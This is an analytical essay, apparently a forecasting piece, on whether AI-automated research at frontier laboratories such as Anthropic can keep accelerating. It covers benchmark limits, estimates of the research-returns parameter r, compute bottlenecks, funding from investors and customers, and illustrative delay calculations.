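If Anthropic's research did accelerate, it did so while most firms elsewhere were still giving agents little of their work. That would contradict a strong version of the shared-requirements reply, in which agents can't speed up AI research much until they are good enough for ordinary jobs. In that case, an insurer who found the agents available in early 2026 useless for handling claims would have been badly wrong to conclude that they would soon be of little help to an AI laboratory.

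The reply is stronger when applied to full automation. METR reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's agents need help with most long tasks and do little planning. The same weaknesses keep agents from working unsupervised in other professions. People in the laboratories make up for them by choosing the tasks and correcting the agents, which is easier for experts in both the work and the tools.

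An insurer could in principle do the same, but saving a claims handler two hours is worth much less than saving a researcher two hours, which may be worth hundreds of dollars. The claims handler's agent may also cost nearly as much to run and supervise. Most offices would struggle to justify the $600 or more a day that the median OpenAI researcher was using in August. So agents of the same ability can be worth using in a laboratory but not in an ordinary firm.

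METR's assessment is the closest thing yet to an audit inside a laboratory, and it makes insurers' experience with AI agents almost irrelevant to whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research in the past year. But no audit has yet established whether agents will soon run the whole research cycle, so slow adoption is still somewhat useful evidence for forecasting that.

### What benchmark scores leave out

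METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can grade and laboratories can easily train models on. Faster research could therefore improve models rapidly at such tasks but much less at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment has measured the wrong thing.

As an extreme case, suppose a laboratory doubles its rate of improvement on everything software can grade but makes no progress on research judgment. An index of benchmark scores would accurately show the doubled rate, but the laboratory would be no closer to agents that could decide which recipe to use in a large training run.

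Nobody thinks AI's research judgment has stayed the same, but Epoch AI's hand-graded tests show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely at research work. A faster rise in benchmark scores is good evidence that AI is becoming more useful for research, but it doesn't show how quickly the slowest parts of research are being automated.

The scores are also becoming less informative about the tasks they do cover. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks in its index, Bot Mutiny reports, so fewer questions distinguish one model from the next. Kinniment and colleagues describe a similar problem with public models, whose AI research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the pace at Anthropic doubles again in 2027, the benchmarks METR used this autumn may be too easy to measure the increase.

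## Whether faster research depends on customers' money and data

Anthropic's research sped up while the company was using money from customers and investors to buy chips at an enormous rate. Premise 4 of the laboratory argument is that the speed-up from automated research is large and sustains itself without outside customers, so the speed-up has to continue even if that money stops growing. One test is to imagine a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and ask whether AI could keep accelerating its research.

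### The loop on fixed hardware

On fixed hardware, models improve only through better software, which here includes training methods and data as well as code. Software efficiency doubles when a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better software cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

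Better software gives a laboratory more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, from the same chips. But ideas get harder to find. The number r measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and effort grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the laboratory is working twice as fast. So each doubling takes

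2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The right-hand column below assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | More than 500 years |

If r is one half, there would be no intelligence explosion even if AI did all the research. This contradicts I. J. Good's view that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

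The value of r need not stay constant. If a laboratory's code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at and progress then stalls on the rest.

### Estimates of r

Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Research staff and experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold.

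Other reasonable estimates give very different values of r. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. If efficiency tripled but inputs grew fourfold, r would be 0.8. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so inputs may well be growing faster now. Nobody can yet measure r well enough to tell whether the loop would accelerate or die out.

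In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) examines a possible bias in measures of laboratories' progress. Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a design called mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. Laboratories have kept enlarging their training runs, so their measured progress includes gains they would not have had on fixed hardware.

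Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a year earlier, when the largest runs were only a few times smaller. In another of his invented examples, a year's progress looks like a 3.3-fold gain at the new scale and a 2.5-fold gain at the old one. Correcting for the difference would lower r by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 2, but it would push an r of 1.2 below the threshold.

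Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason to worry less. Laboratories may have found methods that suit ever larger runs because they were planning such runs. If they were short of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

### Is the loop strong enough already?

AI does not do all the research yet, so whether the loop currently sustains itself depends on both r and how much a better model adds to research effort.

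Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

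The economists estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the first version of Claude Code. Even if engineers at Anthropic were right that AI had made them four times as productive, which the economists doubt, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded.

But 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else raises r to 1.6 and lowers the threshold to about 9%, almost exactly the current estimate.

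Two of the economists called this calculation "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They discussed several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR later found that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled. This is consistent with the paper's estimate, because AI can make research much faster without the process becoming self-sustaining.

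### Do experiments cap the loop?

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Whether this limits how far AI can speed up its own development depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, a thousand times the labour on a fixed number of chips makes progress about 45 times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. If tasks are instead weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and labour and chips keep the weights 0.55 and 0.45, even infinite labour makes progress only 2.2 times as fast when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one half.

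Under Tadepalli's formula, the loop is still harder to sustain. If labour alone grows in step with efficiency, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, rather than 1, which is demanding given current estimates.

However, better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can test an idea on a model of a given ability, each doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many tests on the same chips, and the threshold returns to 1. But if they have to test it in a run that is, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run, better software does not help, because the same chips can complete no more of those runs than before.

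Historical data aren't yet enough to show which of these cases is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. In their basic model the two are good substitutes, but compute may become a bottleneck if experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models. The estimate is difficult partly because laboratories have always added researchers and chips together, so none has ever had a thousand times too many researchers for its chips.

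Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looks at individual discoveries instead. It catalogues 36 innovations used to train the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. This growth supports the bottleneck view, but it is slower than the growth in chips, and Barnett doubts that compute limits alone would slow innovation dramatically.

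*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need chips. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise makes its forecast of self-improvement conditional, saying the trend leads to a system that designs its own successor if there is "enough compute".

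A lack of new chips therefore seems more likely to slow progress substantially than to put a hard limit on it. This counts against the strict form of premise 4, that a laboratory needs no new chips, but a laboratory could still make rapid progress for a long time on the chips it already has.

### Small training runs, large bills

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, much less than outsiders had typically estimated. Both points at first seem to support the strict form.

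The total includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that the very largest models, such as Mythos, could still be exceptions. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow.

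But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $175 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year.

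Nearly all of the money must go elsewhere, mainly to experiments, running agents for the company's own staff, and serving customers. OpenAI's spending was similar in 2024, when final training runs used only about 10% of its research compute. So small training runs are evidence that algorithms matter a great deal, but not that a laboratory could find them cheaply.

### From customers to chips

If the speed of research depends on chips, customers' money matters because it pays for some of the chips directly and helps persuade investors to pay for the rest.

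According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading laboratories' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The annualised rate for 2026 was about eightfold, although annualising a few good months can exaggerate a trend. Todd likes revenue as a measure of progress because companies don't keep paying for useless tools.

Still, Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories get most of their budgets from outside investors rather than from sales. In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That would pay for two years of Anthropic's computing at the third quarter's rate of spending, but for less than one year if the bill keeps growing fourfold a year.

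Those investors' motives are unclear. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. Some investors may have been betting on automated research, and others on selling agents to insurers and banks. If enough of them were betting on automated research, a laboratory could raise money on the strength of its research even while ordinary firms remained unimpressed by its agents.

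Investors can also lose confidence quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

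Yet Anthropic completed its record share sale two weeks after the worst day. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The autumn's fall did not stop a leading laboratory from raising money, although a weaker company might have had to postpone. A longer slump would be much harder to withstand, because a laboratory whose costs quadruple every year has to keep raising money from investors.

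Local opposition also makes it harder to turn money into computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that if progress still depends on more computing power, even minor friction in deploying models will slow both revenue and further growth. In that case, an insurer's lawyers who delay a purchase would also delay AI progress very slightly.

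The effect takes time, though. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that Nvidia's GB200 systems came out in 2024, but companies only built them at gigawatt scale in 2026. If the next generation takes as long, poor sales of agents in late 2026 would mostly affect the computing power available in 2028 and later.

### How much a funding shortfall would delay progress

An illustrative example gives a sense of the size of the delay. Effective compute is the amount of hardware used in training multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose some goal needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today, algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and hardware grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year, and the laboratory reaches the goal in

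ln 1,000 / ln 18 = 2.4 years

If disappointing sales cut hardware growth from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the date moves to 2.8 years away. This large loss of funding delays the date by only about five months because most of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms.

This may understate the delay, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer chips for experiments. Fewer chips would also mean fewer automated researchers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that the growth of METR's time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. If the same were true of effective compute, cutting hardware growth from threefold to twofold a year would reduce algorithmic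 progress from sixfold to about threefold a year. Reaching the goal would then take 3.8 years.

Their model excludes a self-sustaining software loop by assumption, so its estimate of the delay is roughly an upper one. At the other extreme, AI might double the pace of algorithmic progress, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, whatever happens to hardware.

| Algorithmic progress | Hardware grows threefold | Hardware grows twofold | Delay |
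|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year in both cases | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 5 months |
| Slows in proportion to hardware | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 17 months |
| 36-fold a year in both cases | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | Less than 2 months |

None of these rows shows a delay of decades. A delay that long would require hardware growth to almost stop and algorithmic progress to depend heavily on that growth.

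Money can strengthen the research loop as well as shorten the wait. In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of the research loop to the strength of loops that run through revenue, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. Their figures put the research loop alone at about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5, with r equal to 1). The revenue loops would have to add more than about 0.44, and nobody has yet estimated whether they do. The revenue loops are also slower, because a company has to sell something, then buy and install chips, before the money affects research.

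If research accelerated only with help from the revenue loops, self-improvement would still be real, but premise 4 would be false because the acceleration would depend on customers.

### Customers also use up chips

A chip can't run an experiment while it is serving a customer, so in the short run every AI company has to trade off serving customers against doing research. Nesov speculated that xAI might find it easier to offer a very large model at a reasonable price because it had fewer users than its rivals.

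Suppose one laboratory uses half of its 100,000 chips to serve customers and half for research, and the income lets it quadruple its total number of chips every year. A second laboratory also has 100,000 chips but no customers, so it can use all of them for research, but its total grows by only half each year. The second starts with twice as much research compute, but the first overtakes it after about eight and a half months. After two years, the first has 800,000 chips for research and the second has 225,000.

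A laboratory might therefore do best to turn customers away if it expected a decisive acceleration within six months, but it would want as many paying customers as it could serve if it expected the acceleration to take two years. If a leading laboratory suddenly restricted access to its products despite having enough demand, this could be a sign that it expected the acceleration soon. Outsiders may get some warning, since *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes Anthropic's figures on how it allocates compute.

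### What laboratories learn from customers

Customers who use agents can also supply data, which is one way to get the real-world feedback that Kapoor and Narayanan expect strong AI to need.

But each additional customer helps less. A developer has to observe about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 tasks, and about 30,000 tasks for one that happens once in 10,000. A few thousand early customers can therefore reveal most of the common problems, and after that, ten times as many customers reveal only problems that are ten times rarer.

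More customers of the same kind can't make up for a lack of variety, either. An agent won't learn how an insurer settles a dispute over a flooded basement from the data of another million programmers. Broad adoption therefore matters beyond the revenue it brings in, because it exposes agents to kinds of work that are new to the laboratory.

The loop probably doesn't need such variety. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, and a laboratory's own staff produce plenty of relevant data every day. So even with little help from customers' data, research could accelerate and AI could make very rapid progress in mathematics and programming, while broad abilities, such as settling insurance claims, remained mediocre for lack of that data.

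They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but narrow progress could still spread to other areas. An automated researcher working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, and then an agent could learn an insurer's business from a handful of claims. This would make customers' data much less valuable.

### Coding customers and investors

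A few eager industries can spend enough on AI agents to raise a laboratory's budget without broad adoption, and programming is the obvious candidate.

Suppose half of a laboratory's revenue comes from coding. If that half quadruples in a year while sales to everyone else stay flat, total revenue still grows 2.5-fold. If the same happens the next year, total revenue grows 3.4-fold, because coding starts that year at 80% of the total. Insurers' reluctance would have slowed the laboratory's growth somewhat, but not enough to stop it from buying many more chips. This can't continue for long, because there is a limit to what the world will pay for software.

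Laboratories can also grow by taking a larger share of existing computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that the leading laboratories use less than half of them. Anthropic and OpenAI could increase their share rapidly over the next few years. Epoch AI thinks further growth after that would need an economic transformation.

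If the world's total AI computing power stopped growing, a laboratory with a tenth of it could grow fourfold a year for only about 20 months before it had everything. The total has in fact been doubling every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Cloud companies and their shareholders are paying for that growth, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year because they expect many industries to eventually rent the chips.

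Coding customers and investors can therefore probably fund about the next two years of automated research, provided that investors keep believing in the wider market. Sales to other customers, such as insurers, matter little to a forecast of fully automated research in 2027, because the laboratories have probably already ordered the chips that will run it. They matter much more to a forecast for the mid-2030s, since by then laboratories could keep expanding at this rate only if a large part of the economy were paying for AI.
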